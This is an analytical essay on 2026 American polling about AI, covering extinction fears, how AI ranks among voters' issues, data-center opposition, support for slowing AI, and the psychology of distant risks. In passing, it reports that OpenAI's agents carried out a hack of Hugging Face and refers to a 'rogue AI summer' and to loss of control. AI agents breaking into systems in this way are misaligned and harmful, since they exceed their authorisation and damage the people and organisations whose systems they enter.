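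All of these calculations assume a random sample, but people who sign up to Prolific aren't a random sample of Americans. They spend time online and probably hear more about AI than most Americans do, so the national share could be well below 34%. If this bias were constant from year to year, it would affect the level more than the trend, but it may have changed. Some participants in online studies now use chatbots to write their answers, and a chatbot asked for three possible causes of extinction might well include AI. If more participants did this in 2026 than in 2022, the figure would rise even if public awareness of the risk had not.

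The coding rule may also account for some of the rise from 7% to 34%. Someone who feared intelligent machines in 2022 might have written "technology", which didn't count. By 2026 the same person would probably have written "AI", because the term had become common. This change in vocabulary can't plausibly explain the whole rise.

The Observatory campaigns on the subject, so it has an interest in the result, but it doesn't oversell the finding. It called its method rough and said that some participants don't take every question seriously and some answers are contradictory. It did not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own and put more trust in the comparison with earlier surveys. That seems right, because careless answers distort a trend less if people were equally careless each time.

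Prompted concern in YouGov's surveys fell by 9 points between April 2023 and March 2025, while unprompted awareness in the Observatory's surveys rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% by the end of 2025. A likely explanation is that people who already found the idea worrying when a pollster raised it have become more likely to think of it themselves. However, people who name AI are not necessarily worried about it, because the question asks only for events that "could potentially" cause extinction. A person can list AI third and think all three events very unlikely.

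### Attitudes to AI in general

Pollsters have been asking broader questions about AI for longer, and on the best known of these, opinion changed most before YouGov's series began or soon after. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

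| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's surveys are the most reliable of the long series. Pew recruits its panel at random, and its samples are large, with 10,260 responses in 2021, according to AI Impacts, a research group that lists surveys on AI, and 3,488 in 2026. The concerned share rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known. This was the largest change in the series, and comparisons that start in 2023 leave it out. The share has since stayed within 2 points of its 2023 level, although it kept climbing among adults under 30.

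Pew's answer options don't distinguish mild worry from strong worry. Someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become terrified by 2026 and still give the same answer. Pew did find a change on another repeated question, with 71% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

Answers to YouGov's question about AI's effect on society have changed more than answers to Pew's. The share of Americans who expected the effect to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% the following spring. The shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of human creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose 5 points between March and June 2025, and were within a point of their June levels in April 2026. Fear of extinction rose over the same months, which looks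 more like part of a general souring on AI in early 2025 than the effect of any argument about extinction in particular.

People grew more pessimistic about what AI would do to society, but American workers' concern about their own jobs barely changed. YouGov found that 35% of them were concerned in July 2023 about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026.

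Several repeated measures then stayed flat until the summer of 2026. YouGov (2026) found in February that 45% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy, with no significant change since September 2025. Annenberg's two surveys are a stronger test because 1,241 people took part in both, so a different mix of respondents can't explain any change among them. The share expecting a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% in February and March to 39.5% in June and July. The 95% range for the change is between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 2.

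The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no large shift in what people expected from AI overall. Its method could detect a large shift in opinion about AI, because it showed opposition to new data centers in people's own area rising by nearly 12 points over the same four months. Many individuals must have changed their minds in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out. The correlation between a person's answers in the two surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else.

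### Did the events of 2026 raise the worry?

The Existential Risk Observatory thought the latest rise in its surveys might be due to faster AI progress and what it called the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention. The timing fits, because the August survey came after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face hack. But the previous survey was in December 2025, so the share could have risen at any point in those eight months. It had also risen 9 points between April 2024 and December 2025, before any of these events. The warnings from Anthropic's researchers can't have contributed, since they came in September.

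Reuters/Ipsos polled before and after those September warnings. The Straits Times reported that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 36% in August and 39% in the poll that closed on September 20, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, which alone is too wide to establish a 3-point rise. If the August poll was of similar size, the margin on the change is about 4 points. The September high adds little evidence of a rise, because some month has to be the highest even if opinion never changes.

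In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both described growing worry that month, the latter after a week of warnings. Almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

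Opinium's question is weaker evidence than it looks. People often misjudge why they do things, and a question that suggests a reason makes that reason easy to accept. Someone who used chatbots less because they had lost interest over the summer might still say the warnings were the reason. Records of how much the same people used AI before and after the warnings would be more convincing. Also, most of those who reported a change said only that they had cut down.

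Party politics could also have raised the worry. The rise in YouGov's figures since 2023 is among liberals, whereas an alarming event might be expected to worry people of every political persuasion. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, as The Pulse of NH noted, and some people may be basing their view of AI on their view of him. The events themselves could still have had an effect, because liberals and conservatives may have read the same news and drawn different conclusions.

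The trend is also hard to measure because pollsters and their clients tend to ask about AI when it is in the headlines, which is when worry is likely to be highest. YouGov's first survey followed the open letter of 2023, and the September 2026 polls came during the warnings. Comparing such polls gives little information about the months between them. The surveys of 2025 and spring 2026 are useful partly because they don't all coincide with a scare.

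The best way to isolate the effect of an event is to interview the same people shortly before and shortly after it. Annenberg nearly did this, but its second survey ended too early to catch the reaction to OpenAI's admission. The existing evidence suggests that general opinion of AI was roughly level from mid-2025 until the early summer of 2026, and several signs suggest that worry rose after that. The events are the obvious explanation, but it is still unclear how much they raised fear of extinction in the whole population.

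It is also unclear whether the rise has lasted. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. This figure can't be compared directly with the 37% in September who told Public First that the risk was significant or the outcome almost certain, because the two polls used different scales, and The Pulse of NH gave no earlier result for the October question. Concern in YouGov's series had peaked before, at 46% soon after the open letter of 2023, and fell to 37% within two years.

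## Where does the risk rank among other worries, and what do people want done?

People rank AI far below nuclear war as a possible cause of human extinction, and they rank extinction below hacking and job losses among the harms AI might do. In early June 2026, 27% of American voters thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put it among their top two political issues. Most Americans still want AI companies to slow down, and nearly a third want them to stop until someone can evaluate how safe their systems are.

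### Among causes of extinction

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. It estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war and 4% AI. Climate change came second, and an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%) also ranked above AI, which came last of the five specific causes. The 2,444 respondents were volunteers from the website Prolific, which the Existential Risk Observatory also uses. To estimate the views of all American adults, Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied between different kinds of people, then weighted each kind by its share of the adult population.

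A question that allows only one choice exaggerates differences, because someone who thinks nuclear war is slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction gives the same answer as someone who thinks AI is harmless. In the same poll, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so within ten. Only 4% put AI first, so most of that 22% must have thought another cause was more likely. The gap was much smaller when YouGov asked people that month to rate each cause separately. In those ratings, 70% called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 44% said the same of AI, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. The ratio of nuclear war to AI was about 10 to 1 when people could choose only one cause.

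In August 2025, YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose up to three causes. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war, roughly three to seven times as many. The difference from the 2023 ranking may partly reflect changes in opinion or differences between countries, but it may also reflect the question format, since people with three choices can include AI as their second or third.

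The Existential Risk Observatory also let respondents give three answers but showed them no list, and 24% named AI in December 2025. This is odd, because people usually mention a subject less often when nobody has suggested it. One reason could be that Prolific's volunteers hear more about AI than most people do. Another could be that the Observatory asked what could cause extinction, whereas YouGov asked what was most likely to. YouGov's list would also have reminded people of asteroids and pandemics, which then competed with AI for the three answers, so a low rank on a list depends partly on what else is on it.

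Both rankings also predate the events of 2026. The Observatory's figure had risen to 34% by August of that year, so AI may well rank higher now than it did in YouGov's survey, though it was far behind nuclear war then.

### Among the harms AI might do

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More saw a high risk of job losses (65%) and hacking (73%).

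Extinction comes last of those three, but respondents were asked how high each risk is, and people already know that hacking happens. They only have to expect more of it to call it a high risk, while calling extinction a high risk means seeing at least a serious chance of something that has never happened. It would be very strange if equal numbers of people rated the two as high risks. A third of the country is a lot of people to see a high risk of everyone dying, even if twice as many see a high risk of losing jobs.

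The categories also overlap. Someone who remembered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might have counted that as hacking, though it is also an example of the loss of control that worries researchers.

When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing the harm autonomously. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to hurt others.

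This is a fair summary of the ranking, but many of the 52% were also worried about human survival. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten it. Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of adults must have had this concern and still thought people the greater danger. Respondents were choosing between humans and agents as the source of harm, so their answers don't show how bad they expected the harm to be. Some may expect a terrorist or a government to cause a catastrophe with AI's help. Others may take "harm to humanity" to mean much more common harms than extinction, such as fraud and propaganda.

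In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. That same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so many people who say they are concerned evidently don't spend much time worrying. Rethink Priorities pointed out that it had no equivalent figures for other subjects, however. Americans may worry just as little about nuclear war on an ordinary day.

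It also found that everyday worry was linked most strongly to an expectation that AI would do more harm than good, and less strongly to an expectation of extinction within 50 years. So even in 2023, much of the worry about AI seems to have been about ordinary harms.

### Among political issues: The Argument's poll

The Argument asked the same 3,008 registered voters about extinction and their top issues, so we can see how far the answers overlap. According to Jain, 25% of voters called extinction from AI likely but didn't list AI as one of their top two issues. The rest of the table follows by subtraction, since 27% of voters in total called extinction likely and 6% listed AI as a top issue.

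| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Only 2% of voters, or about 60 people in the sample, did both. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share who ranked AI highly was therefore

2 / 27 = 7.4%.

That is hardly more than the 6% of voters overall, or the 5.5% (4 / 73) of those who did not call extinction likely. If the two answers were unrelated, 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) would have given both, and the poll found about 2%.

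These figures are rough because the 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the unrounded difference lies between 1% and 3%. The share of people expecting extinction who rank AI highly could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 11%, and sampling error widens that range. They could be about twice as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, or slightly less likely. Even allowing for rounding, at least around nine in ten of them put two other issues first.

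Of the 6% who ranked AI highly, about two thirds did not call extinction likely, so they were presumably thinking of jobs or some other harm. Because the figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a little under half to about 85%. Even at the low end of that range, it would be a mistake to treat the 6% as a count of voters whose main worry is human extinction.

The poll's timing, like its limit of two choices, may make AI look less important to people than it is now. The interviews ended on June 3, weeks before the Hugging Face hack and months before researchers' warnings became front-page news. The November 2026 midterm elections are a chance to see whether those events moved AI up the list.

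### Among political issues: the 2026 midterms

Voters seem to have cared more about AI by the autumn, but it stayed well behind the economy. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. The economy came first, with 84% calling it very important. AI came eleventh with 44%, just below abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and just above the size of the federal government (43%) and environment and climate policy (41%).

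Pew's 44% is over seven times The Argument's 6%, mostly because Pew let voters call any number of issues very important. Its percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI's share was a little below the 51% average across issues. The table shows how much AI's share depends on the answers a poll allows.

| Poll | What voters could say | Economy or living costs | AI |
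| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Very important to their vote, for any number of 16 issues | 84% | 44% |
| Voter Poll, November 2026 | A crucial or major factor in their vote | About 90% | 56%, including data centers |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | A high priority for the next Congress | About 80% | About 40%, for new laws on AI |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | One of their top two issues | | 6% |

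The second row comes from a survey of midterm voters. CNN reported that 23% of them called AI and data centers crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The Associated Press reported in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), published by Boston 25 News, that about a quarter called AI crucial.

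These three matching results almost certainly come from one poll. According to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*, CNN, CBS, the Associated Press and three other news organisations shared a survey called the Voter Poll, conducted by the research firm SSRS. The Associated Press said it covered roughly 100,000 voters, so chance error is small, but any flaw in the question affects every outlet that reported the answers. The outlets also describe the subject differently, as "AI", "AI data centers" or "AI and data centers", so it is hard to know what voters were rating.

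It is unclear how much concern about AI rose between the 6% of early summer and this 23%, because the two questions differed and no poll seems to have repeated The Argument's question in the autumn. Some of the rise may be real, since so much happened in between. But the later question let voters call several things crucial. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (2026), CNN's analysis republished by Scripps News, reports that 62% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, so at least a fifth must have chosen both. The later question also put data centers together with AI, while The Argument asked about AI.

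The Voter Poll did have a question that allowed only one answer, about the most important issue facing the country. About four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). AI wasn't one of the six options (the economy, the state of democracy, crime, foreign policy, healthcare and immigration), so the results aren't evidence that hardly anyone would put it first.

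In Gallup's pre-election poll, voters also put other issues first, led by the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Of the 1,057 registered voters polled, 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, 50% said the same of healthcare and 47% of the war (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). Climate change came last of the 11 issues, at 29%, although it was the second most common choice when Rethink Priorities asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. AI is therefore not the only danger that people think could end humanity but rank low among political issues.

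An Emerson poll in September put AI higher, ranking its regulation immediately after immigration and gasoline prices, with the war with Iran first, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. This is a second-hand account that gives no percentages for AI, and warnings from AI researchers were in the headlines that month. Still, the ranking fits with the Pew and Voter Poll results in suggesting that by the autumn AI had become an ordinary political issue, much like abortion or gun policy, which many people care about but relatively few put first.

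### A high rank among fears

Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears seems to contradict all this. It asks people how afraid they are of a long list of things, and in 2026 two fears about AI made the top ten, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, another world war second, "AI harming the political process" third, and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI hurting the environment came just below high medical bills, which were 18th, and AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were both in the top 25.

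NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,221 adults online between April 7 and 21, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on the Greek news site Gazzetta.gr. Of these adults, 61.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt officials, compared with 58% for a world war, 51.9% for AI harming politics and 49.7% for AI hurting the economy.

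But the ranks mean less than the headlines suggested. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) noted that the margin of error, 3.79 points, is too large to establish the order from third to tenth. For example, 51.8% feared a loved one becoming seriously ill, only 0.1 points below the share who feared AI harming politics. The article also reported that the researchers first included questions about AI in 2026, so the survey can't answer the Marketplace presenter's question about whether AI was "climbing the ranks". AI may already have been a top-ten fear the year before.

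The five AI fears that Marketplace described concern politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships. None of them is about extinction, so a person could be terrified by all five and still expect humanity to survive.

It also seems normal for many more people to fear something than to call it the top issue. Most people are afraid of a family member falling seriously ill, but it would be odd for them to call that the country's top political issue. Corruption is a closer comparison to AI because politicians can do something about it. It was the most widespread fear in the Chapman survey, yet when Pew asked voters an open question about the issues that mattered to them, only 9% named government ethics, which put it second after the economy, according to UA.News. Compared with that 9%, the 6% for AI in The Argument's poll looks less like indifference, although The Argument allowed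 two answers and the questions weren't the same.

### Data centers and jobs are separate worries

None of the election polls in the table above listed extinction as a separate item. Voters rated "AI", "AI and data centers" or new laws on AI, so the results include people who dislike AI for any reason. Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, account for some of the anger. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that local critics say the centers are loud, lower property values, use up power and water, and raise utility bills. By the summer, 61% of people in the Annenberg survey opposed new data centers nearby.

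Building the data center somewhere else would settle the complaints about noise and property values, and perhaps water, but not the fear that AI might kill everyone. The pollsters asked mainly about local construction. Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centers near them, while 8% like such leaders. CBS News found that large majorities in cities, suburbs and rural areas oppose having a data center in their community.

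Opposition to data centers is partly about AI itself, as well as local concerns. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were against a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. For some people, a data center may be the only part of the AI industry they can vote against. But people can expect AI to do more harm than good without expecting it to cause extinction, and the same pattern would appear if they were mainly worried about their jobs.

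It's also hard to say how many votes the subject changed. CBS News reported that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most voters who opposed the centers backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed data centers and still voted mainly for Republicans. Among those who voted for Democratic House candidates, 98% disapproved of President Trump, so most of them had another reason to vote as they did.

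Job losses are the other big ordinary worry. In its September survey, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, whereas views didn't closely follow age or party. Boston 25 News reported that about six in ten midterm voters thought AI would do more to hurt society. The figure doesn't include voters' reasons, but the reporter suggested they might fear that AI could displace workers, or that it could be a financial bubble whose collapse would hit retirement savings, and didn't mention extinction. That interpretation matches the ABC News list, on which about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as of extinction.

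Even on jobs, concern doesn't always lead to support for drastic measures. Jain reported that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which were already the most exposed to AI.

### What people want done about the pace of AI

Most Americans want AI development to go more slowly. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The combined 77% is slightly more than the share who were concerned about human survival.

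Other polls also show a preference for slowing AI development. In Public First's September poll for Politico, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). CBS News found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely.

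"Very few" and Quinnipiac's 30% probably differ because they refer to different kinds of stopping. CBS News was reporting on stopping AI altogether, while Quinnipiac's option was to stop only until somebody could evaluate the systems. That option has no fixed length, because researchers disagree about whether anyone knows how to show that a very capable system is safe. People could have chosen it whether they expected the stop to last a few months or decades.

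The Politico figures are more evenly split than Quinnipiac's because people who only want to slow down had to choose between a pause and continuing, or stay undecided. About a fifth chose neither. Among those who chose, 61% favoured a pause (48% out of 79%).

Support for a pause was at least as high in 2023. Rethink Priorities estimated then, when ChatGPT was five months old, that 51% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, so 67% of those who took a side supported it. In YouGov's test of different wordings the same month, support was about 60%. Those questions asked whether people supported or opposed one proposal, and people tend to agree with what a pollster proposes. Politico's poll offered continuing forward as an alternative, which removes much of that bias, so the comparison doesn't show that people have become keener on AI since. Nor do these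 figures suggest that the events of 2026 created the demand for a pause, since most of it already existed in 2023.

Most people also want rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Distrust of the companies is probably one reason, as only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in their leaders. CBS News found that people expect companies and the government to share responsibility, and that more want the government to restrict AI than to promote it. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 70% said a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

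People also want things that are hard to combine with a slowdown. Most respondents to the CBS News survey thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. Most also thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. If only American companies slowed down, the United States would lose ground to China, and anyone who wanted both a slowdown and faster development than China would have to give one up. An agreement for both countries to slow down would reduce the conflict, but the survey results don't show how many respondents had that in mind.

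Quinnipiac did mention a downside, slower development, when it asked about safety standards. But 77% of the people in that poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so most of them wouldn't have seen that as a downside. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept standards that delayed a cancer treatment by two years or let a Chinese company take the lead. Support would probably fall, though it's unclear how far.

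### What support for a policy means when the subject ranks low

A poll on a policy measures which side people are on, but not what they would give up to get their way. Suppose a voter supports safety standards for AI but cares most about prices. This voter will choose a candidate who opposes the standards but has a convincing plan for prices over one who supports the standards but has no plan. A politician can conclude from Quinnipiac's 86% to 9% result that voting for safety standards is unlikely to lose them many voters, but the result doesn't show that voting against the standards would.

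The AP-NORC results give a rough idea of how much support drops when people have to treat AI as a priority. While 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, only about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on it to be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten wanted lowering the cost of living to be a high priority, and seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran. Still, AI laws ranked about as high as investigating the Trump administration, an issue many people care about.

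Voters who do rank AI highly may also find it hard to vote on the issue. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who think both parties are wrong on an issue can't use their vote to reward the better one, so an election result can understate how much people care.

Support for a policy that few people have thought about can also be vague. The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) if AI caused widespread problems. The magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that the answer depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000. "Slow down" is at least as vague, since it could mean a few weeks of extra testing before each release or a treaty that limits how much computing power anyone may use.

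Still, people's answers about a pause at least partly reflect their views on AI. Rethink Priorities found that those who supported one tended to worry more about AI, expect more harm from it and think extinction more likely within 50 years, as they should if they mean what they say. Support also exceeded opposition in every demographic group it examined. It judged that the public would be broadly receptive to well-designed regulation, but that more extreme positions might have little mass appeal. That was in 2023, when 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. By September 2026, in a differently worded question about people's day-to-day lives, Quinnipiac found that 34% expected more good and 53% more harm, so the judgement about more extreme positions may be out of date.

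An issue that voters rank low can become important quickly. Jain compared AI to abortion as it stood before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He said polls had shown that overturning Roe would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only when it happened. The comparison is limited because abortion had divided the parties for decades and voters knew which candidates to blame, while half of Americans agree with neither party on AI. The effect also seems to fade. Pew found that abortion was considerably less central to Democratic voters in 2026 than in 2022, and among all voters it was only two points ahead of AI.

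## Why would people who fear a catastrophe not put it first?

Even people who think human extinction quite likely tend to treat preventing it as one important task among several, and psychologists don't yet know why. Two of the usual explanations, that the danger feels remote and that other problems compete with it for attention, fit the 2026 polls fairly well. Another, that people don't know the case for worrying, fits badly, at least for the quarter of voters in The Argument's poll who called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues, since they already accepted the conclusion. Feeling powerless could explain a lot, but hardly anyone has tested whether it does. Most of the research is about climate change or extinction from any cause, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

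### The danger feels distant and abstract

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels because it is far in the future, would happen somewhere else or seems unlikely. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people take precautions more from worry than from calculation, and that climate change worries them little because it feels remote. On her account, people judge danger in two ways. One is fast, emotional and based on experience, as when we avoid a food that once made us ill. The other is slow, uses rules such as the laws of probability, and has to be taught. When the two judgments conflict, people usually follow the emotional one, so a person can work out that a risk is serious and still not feel alarmed.

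Distant events provoke a weaker emotional reaction because people picture them in general terms and near events in detail, an idea Weber took from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. People think of flooding in 30 or 50 years as an abstraction, but they can picture what a hurricane due tomorrow might do to their house. Human extinction is very abstract, and nobody has experienced it.

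In one experiment Weber described, people chose between a certain $9 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of nothing. Of those who saw the odds on a chart, 72% took the certain $9, compared with only 24% of those who had to discover the odds by drawing cards from two decks. People who learn from experience give a rare bad outcome less weight because they have seldom met it recently, but when it does happen, they give it too much weight for a while.

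If the same is true of AI, worry about catastrophe should be low in quiet times, jump after an alarming incident and then fade. Jain argued similarly about The Argument's poll that the danger "stays theoretical" for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worried that only a crisis would move AI up the list. AI ranked higher among election issues by the autumn, which fits this prediction, but the polls' questions differed, so this is weak evidence.

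Distance would also explain why about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses from AI as saw a high risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction have not kept people engaged, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story relates to their own lives. They reported that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they know the practical problem well but also have a stake in which messages get funded. Job losses may also be more likely than extinction, in which case people would worry about them more even if both felt equally close.

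Research on climate change gives reasons to doubt that psychological distance keeps people from acting. After a systematic review of the literature, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, concluded that there was little evidence that distance is a major barrier. Polls show that most people think climate change is happening now and close to home. Those who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably make people do more. The theory may not even predict that it would. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, which reports two experiments, reducing distance should change how people reach a decision without in itself making them more willing to act.

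Distance can't be the only reason AI ranks low among voters' issues, because a danger can feel close and still rank low. Climate change, for example, came last of the 11 issues in Gallup's pre-election poll. Many voters already disliked data centers and worried about jobs in early June, yet only 6% put AI in their top two issues for any reason. Distance might still explain why extinction frightens people less than unemployment does.

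### Other worries crowd it out

The "finite pool of worry" is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one concern grows, others shrink. It goes back to work by psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, and Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If the idea is right, rising prices and the war with Iran should have made Americans less worried about AI.

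Those subjects did rank above AI in 2026, but a ranking can't test the idea, because it always puts some concerns below others. To test it, researchers have to measure each concern separately and see whether one falls as another rises.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for them and their families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the middle of the pandemic, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. But people talked about the climate far less, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" falling from 0.145% to 0.064%.

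In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found a difference between worry and attention. They tracked worries, attention, news and tweets in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 became the dominant issue, attention to climate change dropped but worry about it did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

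A voter asked to name the top issues probably reports what has been on their mind lately, whereas a poll question about extinction directs their attention to that risk. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Limited attention could therefore lead the same person to express strong concern about extinction when asked directly and leave it off their list of top issues, without having become any less worried.

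Some evidence supports the stronger version. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, cite studies in which concern about climate change fell during the recession that followed 2008, and an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Their own survey, conducted by telephone in autumn 2023 with 2,014 Ukrainians, is evidence against that version. About half the respondents said the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56% were highly worried about bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least.

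That result is limited evidence. The survey was conducted at a single time, so it can't show that the war caused the worry, and people who tend to give extreme answers would have done so on both questions. It also asked about weather that people might personally experience in the next three years, which is not a distant risk. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on worry.

### Do warnings about extinction displace worry about AI's present harms?

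Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

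They assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks from AI, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

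The table shows how the headlines about existential risk affected people's ratings. The P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because running many tests produces some low values by chance. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted P |
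| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
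| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

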